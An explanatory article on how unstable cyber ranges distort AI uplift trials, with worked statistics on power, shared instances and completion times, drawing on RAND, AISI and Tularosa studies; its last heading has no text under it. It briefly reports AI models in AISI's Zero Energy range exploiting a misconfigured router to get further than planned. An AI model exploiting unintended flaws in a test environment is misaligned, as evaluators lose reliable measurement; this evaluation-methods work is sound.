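# Unstable test networks in cyber uplift trials: added noise, biased comparisons and how to handle broken sessions

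## How can a faulty test network change the result of an AI uplift trial?

An AI uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. That change is called uplift, and it can be zero or negative. Researchers give the system to some participants (the AI arm), withhold it from the others (the control arm) and compare the results. Governments and AI developers increasingly rely on such trials to judge a model's risks. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running these studies in fields that included biosecurity, cybersecurity and education.

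In a cybersecurity trial, the task is usually to break into a computer network. Researchers cannot let volunteers attack a real company's network, so they build a simulated one. It has many components and can crash, slow down or start in the wrong state. The participant's score then reflects the fault as well as the participant's performance.

Uplift trials assign AI access at random. If participants chose for themselves, the more experienced might pick the AI more often, and their better results would owe as much to experience as to the AI. Random assignment prevents this by making the arms alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else that participants bring with them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses this under internal validity, which is whether a difference between arms can credibly be attributed to AI access.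 But random assignment balances only what exists before it takes place. By itself, it doesn't guarantee that later events, such as a server crash three hours into the task, are equally common or equally disruptive in both arms.

### The RAND trial

RAND, a non-profit research institution, ran one such trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned it to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, about half of whom had AI access. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues,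 2026) adds that participants had eight hours and that those with AI access used the models as chatbots.

The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and submit it as proof. They formed three attack chains, each a series of steps towards a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates for completing a whole chain were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced differences of that size in a trial this small. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but chance could plausibly explain these differences too.

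Novices gained most from AI on the opening questions in the chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people enough of a start and enough motivation to carry on. A network fault in the first hour would therefore disturb the part of the task where AI helped novices most.

Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer a query, and 40 per cent of those, a fifth of the AI arm, needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals are part of AI access, and so part of the effect under study, because the model is behaving as its developer built it to. This separates them from crashes, although both take time and frustrate people. Refusals can still cause problems if their frequency changes partway through. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more often after an update, while the team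 was still preparing its experiment. An outage of the chatbot service, unlike a refusal, is an equipment fault, and it can affect only the AI arm.

RAND's published summary does not include the number of sessions in which the network failed, or a rule for excluding or repeating those sessions. Nothing in the summary suggests that faults distorted the results, but it does not contain enough information to rule that out.

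### What a cyber range contains

The simulated network is a cyber range, an isolated set of computers built for people or programs to attack or defend. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) used one to study how skilled human attackers make decisions. It imitated a medium-sized company with about 40 virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a larger host) running web, file, email and directory services. Virtual routers and switches divided the machines into zones, and an intrusion detection system monitored the traffic. Scripts generated a steady flow of browsing, emails and file transfers that could hide an attacker's activity. Every attacker started from the same place, a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack tools installed.

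Each participant in GAMBiT attacked a separate clone of this network. Each running copy is called an environment instance. In some trials, several participants share one instance, so a single fault affects all of them. A session is one participant's timed attempt, and a sitting is a group of sessions that run together. A GAMBiT session filled two eight-hour days, and *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), a companion paper on the design, divides it into four stages with a self-report every hour. The corporate network in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. Throughout that time, the machines needed for each step have to be running and reachable when the attacker gets to them.

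Participants attack the test network but never the systems that support it, which are the host servers, the software that copies and resets instances, the remote connection, the logging and the scoring program. An environment failure is a fault in the network or these supporting systems that is not an intended part of the task and can change the outcome.

The words about intention matter in that definition, as AISI's range Zero Energy shows. Zero Energy simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company, and its builders planted no route to compromise, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they ran badly on virtual machines nested inside other virtual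 machines. This made the network easier to attack, but AISI did it knowingly, so it is a simplification of the task rather than a failure. The same range also had a misconfigured router that let the models in further than anyone had planned, which was a failure. A participant often cannot tell the two apart, because a server that does not answer looks the same whether a designer locked it or it crashed.

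### One session, from launch to score

Before each session, software restores the network from a snapshot, a saved copy of the state of every machine, and the machines then need time to boot and connect to one another. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines in Crate, a range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains. They let the network settle for half an hour after each restore before they started an episode. A trial with many volunteers and a fixed closing time may not have half an hour to spare. If the restore overruns, the participant gets a **late start**. Losing thirty minutes of an eight-hour session removes only about 6 per cent of the working time, but a participant who would have found the last flag in the final few minutes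 no longer completes the task.

The network may also come up on time in the **wrong starting state**, which can raise or lower scores. In Zero Energy, the router error let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Leftovers from an earlier attempt have a similar effect. When RAND later gave its challenges to AI agents, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress left by another. On Crate, the error made the defenders' task harder. A technical mistake left the machine where the attacker entered without the monitoring software that all the others ran, so the defenders could neither see what happened on that machine nor shut the attacker out of it. Nobody noticed until the evaluation was over.

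Suppose the network worked at the start and the participant is two hours in, with a foothold on one machine and a plan to reach the mail server. If the mail service has stopped, the plan fails however good it is. A **dead service** wastes a few minutes if the attack can proceed without it. If the attack can't, the participant misses every later step and is scored as having got stuck at step five. The effect also depends on how participants interpret the lack of response. An experienced attacker may suspect a crash and report it, while a novice is more likely to decide that the idea was wrong and abandon the correct path.

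**Slow machines** are harder to spot because they still work. When too many instances share a host, scans and password guessing take longer, and a scanning tool with too short a timeout can list an open service as closed. Overload can also cause commands to be lost. On Crate, commands to switch off or isolate a computer sometimes never took effect, in some cases because the monitoring software's event queue was full.

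Participants can also **lose their connection** to the range. How often this happens will vary with the set-up, but other online research gives a rough idea. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase* (2022), which includes an online group experiment, reports that 4 per cent of subjects in its pilots had random problems with latency, the delay on their connection. The same rate in a trial of 157 people would affect about six. AI systems can be interrupted too. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, and that an infrastructure problem cut one further run short.

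A **broken flag checker** can make the final score wrong. The checker is the program that compares the participant's answer with the right one. If a reset gave the instance a new flag and the checker still holds the old one, it rejects a correct answer. The participant loses the point and may spend the next hour looking for an error that does not exist. A scoring rule can also penalise something that never happened. Nyberg and colleagues counted a shutdown against their defenders from the moment the command was sent, so whenever a command got lost, the score included a penalty for switching off a computer that was still running.

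Some of these faults are obvious within minutes, but the dangerous ones produce a believable result. For several rounds of the Crate experiments, the tool that was supposed to attack the network had in effect stopped attacking. The team was testing only active defenders at the time and attributed the attacker's poor performance to good defence. They discovered the problem when they added a defender that did nothing and it scored very well. After that, they ran the attacker unopposed in the first slot of each day to check that it still succeeded. The experiments tested software, with no human participants and no AI arm in the sense of an uplift trial, but an uplift trial could easily make the same mistake and attribute an equipment fault to the AI.

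### Skill, AI, environment and chance

One can write the outcome of a session as a sum:

*score = skill + AI effect + environment effect + chance*

or, in symbols, *Y* = *S* + *τA* + *E* + *ε*. *S* is the score that the participant would reach on average without AI on a working network. *A* is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, so that the uplift *τ* (the Greek letter tau) counts only for people with access. *E* is what environment failures add or take away, and *ε* (epsilon) covers the rest, from a lucky guess to a bad night's sleep.

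Take two participants with a skill of 50 points, and let AI be worth 10. The one in the control arm has a clean session and scores 50. The one in the AI arm loses an hour to a dropped connection, which costs 10 points, and scores 50 as well. The AI helped, and the scores do not show it. Researchers observe only *Y*, and they estimate the uplift by subtracting the control arm's average from the AI arm's average. What they get is

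*observed difference = τ + gap in skill + gap in environment effect + gap in chance*

where each gap is the AI arm's average minus the control arm's. Randomisation makes the gaps in skill and chance zero on average over many imagined repetitions of the trial. The gap in environment effect is zero on average only if the faults have nothing to do with the arm.

The sum is a simplification. In the RAND trial, faults could hardly have lowered completion of the two harder chains, because almost nobody was going to complete them anyway. A crash that ends a session lowers completion most among people who were about to succeed, so equally frequent crashes can still affect the two arms by different amounts. A fault that is identical in every instance cancels out when one arm's result is subtracted from the other's, but it may still change the uplift itself. If a misconfigured router had let every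 RAND participant skip the opening steps, both arms would have had the same head start, but the novices would have skipped the questions on which AI helped them most.

With those reservations, faults do two kinds of harm. In an invented example close to RAND's result for novices, each arm has 40 novices, and 17 finish the easiest chain with AI while 10 finish it without, a difference of 17.5 percentage points. If faults stop three of the people who would have finished, the difference shrinks to 10 points when all three are in the AI arm and grows to 25 when all three are in the control arm.

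Faults that are unrelated to trial arm add noise. Chance determines which arm loses more participants, so the errors tend to cancel over repeated trials, but each trial's estimate is less certain. In the terms of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, noise weakens statistical conclusion validity, so a sound trial may miss a real effect or measure it too imprecisely to be useful. Adding participants helps, provided that their sessions do not all fail together.

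Differential failure, where the frequency, timing or consequences of failures differ between the arms, biases the result. For example, the chatbot service may go down, or people with AI may launch more scans and overload their own instances. Either problem could cause the three lost completions to fall on the AI arm, and would tend to do so again if anyone repeated the trial. This damages internal validity because part of the difference between the arms comes from the equipment. Recruiting more people does not remove the bias, so a trial ten times the size would still produce a distorted figure, but with a narrower margin of error.

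## How much statistical power does an unstable environment cost?

If faults favour neither arm, researchers can usually offset the added noise by recruiting more participants, and they can estimate how many more before the trial begins. That number depends on how severe the faults are, whether they affect one participant at a time or a whole group, and whether the trial records points, success or time.

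### Variance, standard error and power

Variance measures how widely scores spread. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Within one arm everybody has the same access to AI, so the differences in score come from skill, the environment and chance. If these are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

*variance of scores = variance of skill + variance of environment effect + variance of chance*

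For the same average loss of points, a few severe crashes reduce precision more than widespread mild faults. Suppose that skill contributes a standard deviation of 20 points to scores and chance contributes 10, so the variance on a perfect network is 400 + 100 = 500. A fault that occurs at random with probability *f* and lowers the score by *L* points adds *f*(1 − *f*)*L*² to the variance. If 15 per cent of sessions crash and each crash lowers the score by 30 points, the variance rises by 115, or 23 per cent. A slowdown that lowers the score by 10 points in 45 per cent of sessions causes the same average loss of 4.5 points but adds only 25 to the variance. If every session lost exactly 4.5 points, the variance would not change.

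The standard error is roughly how far a trial's estimate of uplift tends to fall from the true value. For two arms of *n* people each, it is the square root of 2 × variance ÷ *n*, so halving it takes four times as many people. With 80 people per arm, the crashes in this example raise the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.9.

Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect that exists. More exactly, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, define it as the probability that a statistical test rejects the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, when that hypothesis is false. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and aim for 80 per cent power. The first convention means that an estimate counts as statistically significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The second means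 that the true uplift has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, so that four estimates in five clear it. The two add up to 2.8, which gives the number of people per arm:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × variance ÷ uplift²

To detect an uplift of 10 points, the trial needs 79 people per arm on the perfect network and 97 on the one that crashes.

Shadish and colleagues call this problem "extraneous variance in the experimental setting" and list it among the threats to a statistical conclusion. Their examples are distracting noises and faulty heating. They advise researchers to control such disturbances where possible and measure the rest, so they can account for them in the analysis.

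### Crashes that count as failed attempts

Many cyber tasks end in success or failure, with no points in between. If a proportion *p* of participants succeed, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when half of them do. With success rates *p*₀ in the control arm and *p*₁ in the AI arm, the number needed per arm becomes

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

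If 30 per cent of people complete a task without AI and 48 per cent complete it with AI, the formula gives 111.2, so the trial needs 112 people in each arm. The gap between those completion rates is as large as the one RAND observed among novices on its easiest chain.

If the network crashes at random in 15 per cent of sessions in both arms, and the team scores every crashed session as no success, only 85 per cent of the people who would have succeeded still do. The success rates fall to 25.5 and 40.8 per cent, and the difference shrinks from 18 points to 15.3. The ratio stays at 1.6 because both rates fall by the same fraction. In general, a crash rate *f* in both arms multiplies the difference by (1 − *f*) and leaves the ratio unchanged.

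The smaller difference is harder to detect, so the trial now needs 145 people per arm, 30 per cent more than before. If the team recruits only the original 112 per arm, the trial's power drops from 80 per cent to about 69 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies in medical trials when a questionnaire misses some of the patients whom a treatment has helped. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, worked through a hypothetical trial of 2,000 people in which 80 per cent responded to the treatment and 40 per cent to the control. As long as the questionnaire missed the same share of responders in both groups, the ratio of the response rates stayed at 2, but the difference between them shrank in proportion. Dividing that difference by the share of responders detected restored the true value. A cyber team that knew its failure rate could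 likewise divide an observed difference of 15.3 points by 0.85 to recover the true 18. But the division enlarges the standard error by the same factor, so it corrects the estimate without recovering any power.

The ratio loses this protection when faults create false successes, for instance when an instance still holds progress from an earlier attempt. In the imaginary trial, Cappelleri and Chambers found that wrongly counting 5 per cent of the non-responders as responders lowered the ratio from 2 to 1.88. The ratio falls much further when real success is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of people complete a hard attack chain without AI and 3 per cent with it, so the true ratio is 3. If 1 per cent of the unsuccessful participants in each group are wrongly counted as successes, the rates become about 2 and 4 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 2.

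Suppose instead that the team excludes the crashed sessions. If the crashes are random, the success rates return to 30 and 48 per cent and the only effect is a smaller sample, so the trial has to enrol 111.2 ÷ 0.85, or 131 people per arm.

| Sessions that crash in each arm | People needed per arm if crashes count as no success | People to enrol per arm if the team drops crashed sessions |
|---|---|---|
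| None | 112 | 112 |
| 5 per cent | 122 | 118 |
| 15 per cent | 145 | 131 |
| 30 per cent | 193 | 159 |

Dropping sessions appears to lose less power in every row, but the right-hand column is valid only if the people whose sessions crashed were, on average, no better or worse than everyone else.

The scoring of crashed sessions also matters more when the task is easier. With success rates of 2 and 6 per cent, counting a 15 per cent crash rate as failure raises the required sample by 19 per cent, while dropping the crashed sessions raises it by 18 per cent. With rates of 80 and 95 per cent, counting crashes as failures raises the requirement from 73 people per arm to 180. Nearly everybody succeeds at the easier task when the network works, so there is little noise without crashes, and crashes become the main reason anyone fails. A team that makes its task easier to avoid a trial in which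 nobody finishes therefore loses more statistical power when the network is unreliable.

All of these figures use the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5 per cent for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young and early mistakes can set precedents. At that threshold, the trial needs 189 people per arm without crashes and 246 when 15 per cent of sessions crash and count as failures.

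### Participants who share a network

The crashes discussed so far each affected one person. When ten people share an instance, one slow host or dead mail server holds back all ten, and their results are more alike than those of ten people on separate networks. Each additional person on that instance therefore adds less information about the effect of AI than a person on a separate network would.

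The intraclass correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), expresses this resemblance. Split the variance of the outcome, σ², into a part that comes from differences between instances, σ_b², and a part that comes from differences between people on the same instance, σ_w². Then

ρ = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Sharing an instance doesn't reduce statistical power if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, everyone on an instance gets the same result, so ten people on it provide no more information than one.

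Now put *m* people on each instance, all of them in the same arm. Averaging over one instance makes the personal differences partly cancel, which leaves σ_w² ÷ *m*. The shared part does not cancel, because it is the same for everybody there, so the average for the instance has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w² ÷ *m*. An arm with *k* instances averages *k* of these, which divides the variance by *k*. Replace σ_b² with ρσ² and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)σ², and note that the arm has *n* = *km* people. The result is

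*variance of the arm's average* = (σ² ÷ *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Without sharing, the variance would be σ² ÷ *n*. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which sharing multiplies the variance and therefore the number of people needed. With ten people per instance and ρ = 0.05, it is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the requirement grows from 112 people per arm to about 162, which rounds up to 17 full instances. A trial that kept to 112 people per arm would have about 65 per cent power. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* confirms that the same factor applies to averages, success rates and completion times when all groups are the same size, and cites more elaborate versions for groups of unequal size.

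The value of 0.05 is an assumption, because there appears to be no published intraclass correlation for people who share a cyber range. The nearest comparisons come from education, where a class shares a teacher and a room much as participants share a network. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. With ten people per instance, the trial needs 122 people per arm at ρ = 0.01, 212 at 0.10 and 312 at 0.20. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers publish intraclass correlations for trials with grouped participants. A few such figures from cyber trials would let later teams plan with measured values.

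Until then, a team can at least calculate how much correlation its crashes alone would cause. Suppose that a crash always takes down a whole instance and nobody on it succeeds. If instances crash with probability *f*, and a proportion *p* of people succeed on a working one, then

ρ = *pf* ÷ [1 − *p*(1 − *f*)]

With a 15 per cent crash rate, ρ is 0.06 in the control arm, where *p* is 30 per cent, and 0.12 in the AI arm, where *p* is 48 per cent. With a 5 per cent crash rate, it is 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. An estimate of 0.05 is therefore not pessimistic for a range that often fails as a whole. Slow hosts or late starts would raise the correlation further.

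By the same calculation, shared crashes require a larger trial than private ones. The trial needs 145 people per arm if 15 per cent of sessions crash one by one and count as failures, but 268 if the same 15 per cent crash in blocks of ten. If a team reports only the percentage of sessions affected, readers can't tell which case applies.

Adding participants does not necessarily solve the problem. If a team keeps four instances per arm and puts more people on each, the differences between individuals average out, but the disturbances shared by everyone on an instance remain. At ρ = 0.05, four instances can never provide more statistical power than 80 independent people would. Six could in principle provide the equivalent of the necessary 112, but only with 266 people on each. It is usually better to run more instances with fewer people on each, even though that means building and maintaining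 more networks.

An analysis that ignores the sharing treats participants as independent and reports a standard error that is too small. Shadish and colleagues warn that researchers who make this mistake find "significant" effects far more often than they should. With a design effect of 1.45, the true standard error is about 1.2 times the reported one, and the risk of a false positive rises from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. Larger groups make this worse, even if the correlation is tiny. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* reports that at ρ = 0.01 the standard error needs to be multiplied by 1.04 with 10 people per group and by 1.41 with 100.

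The design effect in this form applies only when everyone on an instance belongs to the same arm. If both arms share an instance, a disturbance that affects them equally largely cancels out when the team compares them. However, teams often have a practical reason to separate the arms, since this makes it easier to stop the control arm from seeing the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory tasks related to making viruses, and its two arms worked in separate physical spaces. With only one space per arm, a team cannot separate the effect of the space from the effect of the AI.

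### Downtime and completion times

Completion time is an attractive outcome because it distinguishes a participant who finished in two hours from one who needed seven. Downtime affects it differently than it affects success rates. If everyone in both arms loses the same half hour, the difference in completion times stays the same but the ratio shrinks. For example, if a challenge takes 110 minutes without AI and 50 with it, the AI arm is 2.2 times faster. Adding 30 minutes of downtime makes the times 140 and 80 minutes, so the AI arm is only 1.75 times faster.

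Outages usually delay some participants but not others, which widens the spread of completion times. For example, an attack might take six hours on average in the control arm and five in the AI arm, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1.5 hours (a variance of 2.25) in both. If a quarter of the participants in each arm lost two hours to an outage, the variance would rise by 0.25 × 0.75 × 2² = 0.75, or a third. If everyone could work until they finished, the trial would then need a third more people to keep the same power.

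But if sessions are limited to eight hours, a participant who loses two hours to an outage has only six left to do the work, and half of the control arm and a quarter of the AI arm need longer than that. The outage stops slower participants who would otherwise have finished, so researchers never observe their completion times.

| Eight-hour limit | No downtime | A quarter of people lose two hours |
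|---|---|---|
| Control arm unfinished | 9 per cent | 19 per cent |
| AI arm unfinished | 2 per cent | 8 per cent |
| AI's average lead among people who finish | 49 minutes | 41 minutes |
| AI's lead with everyone included, unfinished people counted at eight hours | 57 minutes | 52 minutes |

The true lead is 60 minutes. Comparing only the people who finish understates it even on a perfect network, because the deadline excludes the slowest participants, most of whom are in the control arm. Downtime excludes more of them. The speed-ups that Aguirre and colleagues reported for RAND's trial compare people who completed a challenge, so this bias may affect them, although other differences between the two groups of finishers could raise or lower the figures.

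The measure in the last row of the table, restricted mean time, keeps everyone in the comparison. It is the average time to success up to a fixed limit, with people who never succeed counted at the limit. Hong and colleagues combined it with Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the proportion of participants who have succeeded by each point in the study. In one of their tasks, growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the control arm, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Measured by restricted mean time, the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier in the eight-week study, a significant difference. Because participants worked on several tasks in parallel, Hong and colleagues interpret the six days as a sign of efficiency across the whole workflow rather than of speed at this task.

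Recording the steps that each participant completes can also save information. If the network crashes in the sixth hour, the step count still shows that a participant reached step 20 of a 32-step attack, whereas a pass-or-fail score gives that person the same result as someone who never got past the first machine. In the laboratory trial, the AI arm showed no advantage on the final goal, but it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

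### Reading an insignificant result

A statistically insignificant result may be as compatible with a large uplift as with none. In the earlier invented trial with 40 novices per arm, the estimated uplift is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 38. The interval includes zero, so the result is insignificant, but it also includes uplifts that would more than double the control arm's 25 per cent success rate.

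An insignificant result is weaker evidence against uplift when a trial has less power. Suppose AI either gives no uplift or raises success from 30 to 48 per cent. If it gives no uplift, 95 per cent of trials will produce an insignificant result. If it does raise success, a trial with 112 people per arm will still produce one 20 per cent of the time. An insignificant result from a trial of that size is therefore almost five times as likely if AI gives no uplift, which makes it reasonably good evidence. With 40 people per arm, power is only about 39 per cent, so about 61 per cent of trials would miss the uplift, and an insignificant result is only 1.6 times as likely if there is none. If 15 per cent of sessions also crash and count as failures, power falls to 31 per cent and the ratio to 1.4. Someone who began with even odds would then be only 58 per cent confident that AI gives no uplift.

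Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people to have 90 per cent power, expecting 18.8 per cent of the control arm and 40.4 per cent of the AI arm to complete the core sequence of tasks. Only 6.6 per cent of the control arm and 5.2 per cent of the AI arm did so. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. At the control arm's low success rate, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues attribute the low success rates to tasks that were harder for novices than consultation and pilot tests had suggested. Counting network crashes as failures would also lower success rates, and so reduce power in the same way.

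Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 40 people per arm, the observed difference has to be at least about 21 points to be significant. If the true uplift is 18 points, every significant positive estimate is therefore too high. Subgroup comparisons, such as the one between novices and technical participants in RAND's trial, have even less power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself.

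If a second trial is also small, a second insignificant result does not establish that an effect is absent. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can almost always "replicate" an insignificant finding by using few enough participants. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests, among other methods, for arguing that there is no effect. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide which effects are too small to matter, and claim that there is no meaningful effect only if the data rule out anything larger.

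Safety questions usually concern uplift in one direction. Suppose a team wants to rule out an uplift of more than 10 points, when AI in fact makes no difference and 30 per cent of people succeed in each arm. With the usual 80 per cent power and a one-sided 5 per cent test, the team needs about 260 people per arm, more than twice as many as it needs to detect an uplift of 18 points.

Crashes shrink the observed difference and so make a real uplift look negligible. If 15 per cent of sessions crash and count as failures, a true uplift of 11 points shows up as 9.35, which falls below the 10-point limit. The team would have to lower its limit to 8.5 points to test the same claim, and would then need about 326 people per arm.

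## How large are environment effects in experiments that measured them?

The 15 per cent crash rate in these calculations was an assumption. Real figures are scarce, but the Tularosa study, an experiment on professional penetration testers, reported how many people it lost to faults and why. This gives a rough idea of how often faults occur, but not of how much each one changed a score. Experiments on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, give better evidence of the effect on scores because researchers can run the same agent on the same task many times.

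### The Tularosa study

Tularosa did not involve AI. It tested whether decoys, fake machines planted on a network, slow attackers down, and whether they still do so when attackers expect them. As Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues explain in *The Tularosa Study*, the network either contained decoys or did not, and the researchers either told participants that there might be deception on it or said nothing. This made four conditions, which contributed the following numbers of people to the main analysis:

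| | Told nothing | Told that there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 35 | 28 |
| Decoys | 30 | 30 |

Each participant attacked a separate, identical copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. In the decoy conditions, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but could not be broken into. Participants used identical laptops, and the same proctors read from the same script. The attack lasted six and a half hours, not counting lunch. Most participants came back for a second day on a new version of the network, but the main comparisons use only the first day.

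*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) used separate networks, so a participant who crashed a server could not disrupt anyone else's attempt. But up to ten people at a time shared a room, a proctor and a start time, so a fault could still affect a whole sitting. The study started with 139 participants in 17 sittings and analysed 123. It excluded all five people in the first sitting because of data collection problems, ten in another sitting because it started late, and one person who did not meet the selection criteria. Faults that affected whole sittings therefore caused 15 of the 16 exclusions and removed 11 per cent of participants.

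Two bad sittings out of 17 are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. If sittings fail independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 36 per cent. The direct loss of precision was small, since losing 11 per cent of participants increases the standard error by only about 6 per cent. The effect on the comparison also depends heavily on how the loss was distributed across conditions.

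The researchers put people from the same condition in the same sitting where they could, though some sittings mixed conditions to keep the numbers balanced. They separated conditions to prevent cross-contamination, in which participants learn something meant only for another condition. Proctors told the informed participants aloud that there might be deception, and others in a mixed room might have overheard. Uplift trials may separate their arms for a similar reason.

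The disadvantage is that a fault in one sitting may affect only one condition. If the ten people in the late sitting had all been in the same condition, that condition would have lost about a quarter of its members. Seventeen sittings also leave only about four per condition, so one unusual sitting could noticeably shift a condition's average.

### Which faults count

The figure of 11 per cent depends on the analysis. Ferguson-Walter's doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (2020), counts 138 of the 139 participants as usable, so no sitting was lost altogether, although some of its analyses use fewer people. The 2021 paper excludes the late sitting on the grounds that it lost attack time. In the thesis, Ferguson-Walter writes that this sitting still had time for the attack but ended before people could finish their questionnaires.

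When smaller faults affected part of a participant's data, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues left that person out of only the analyses that needed it. For the keystroke comparison, they removed another 16 people, more than they had lost to both bad sittings, because the recording software had captured too few keystrokes. Participants without decoys typed 10,564 keys on average and those with decoys typed 8,734, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). Experts had identified the faulty recordings by their low counts, but someone who typed very little would also have had a low count. Because the result was so close to the threshold, deciding a few cases differently could have made it insignificant.

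Tularosa had no flags to capture, so the team had to reconstruct each participant's progress from keystrokes, network traffic, chat messages and screen recordings, any of which could fail. The team left flags out so that participants would decide for themselves what was worth reporting. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues argue in *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019) that ordinary capture-the-flag events rarely aim to measure human performance or thinking. In a later article on the study's lessons, *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022), Ferguson-Walter concludes that the task was too open-ended and recommends something between Tularosa and a typical capture-the-flag event.

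That article also advises against running too many people at once, because a single fault can then destroy a large part of the data. Tularosa's limit of ten people per sitting kept the damage small and let the team fix problems before the next sitting. If the same 139 people had come in four sittings of about 35, one failure would have ruined a quarter of the study. But small sittings take longer, and these took 14 months. The network stayed the same during that time, while participants could learn about new attack techniques elsewhere. An uplift trial of that length would also have to deal with changes in the AI models. The Tularosa team piloted both the instructions and the range, but still found small faults once the study had begun.

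### How people respond when a machine does not work

Tularosa's decoys were deliberate, but they resembled accidental faults. Each decoy looked like a working machine on a scan, and every attempt to break into it failed. The study therefore offers randomised evidence on how skilled people behave when part of a network appears to work but doesn't.

In the decoy conditions, 52 per cent of the commands that contained a network address targeted decoys. Participants in these conditions typed an average of 23 commands aimed at real machines, compared with 32 in the conditions without decoys. Thirteen of the 63 people without decoys copied valuable files from the network, compared with six of the 60 with decoys, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

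What participants were told affected how they interpreted failures. Many tried EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. Screen recordings from the group that had decoys but no warning contained 3,015 messages that the attack had failed, against about 1,100 in each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that people who did not suspect deception blamed themselves or their tools and kept trying. The warning also misled one participant, who complained of spending most of the day on false trails laid by the deception, although the network had no decoys.

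These figures are a poor guide to the effect of a real outage. The 50 real machines all kept working and the decoys doubled the number of targets to examine, whereas a failed mail server can block the only route forward. The comparison does suggest that part of a fault's effect is the time people spend trying to explain it.

Participants sometimes cause crashes themselves. As an example of people persisting with a failed plan, Ferguson-Walter describes a participant who attacked a machine with EternalBlue and reported that it seemed to have crashed. The machine recovered, and a second attempt crashed it again. The participant said they would stop trying, but returned two hours later and crashed it a third time. They believed the attack had caused the crashes, as EternalBlue sometimes does. A count of server crashes would include all three, so a crash rate doesn't necessarily measure how often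 the environment itself fails.

### Resource limits in AI benchmarks

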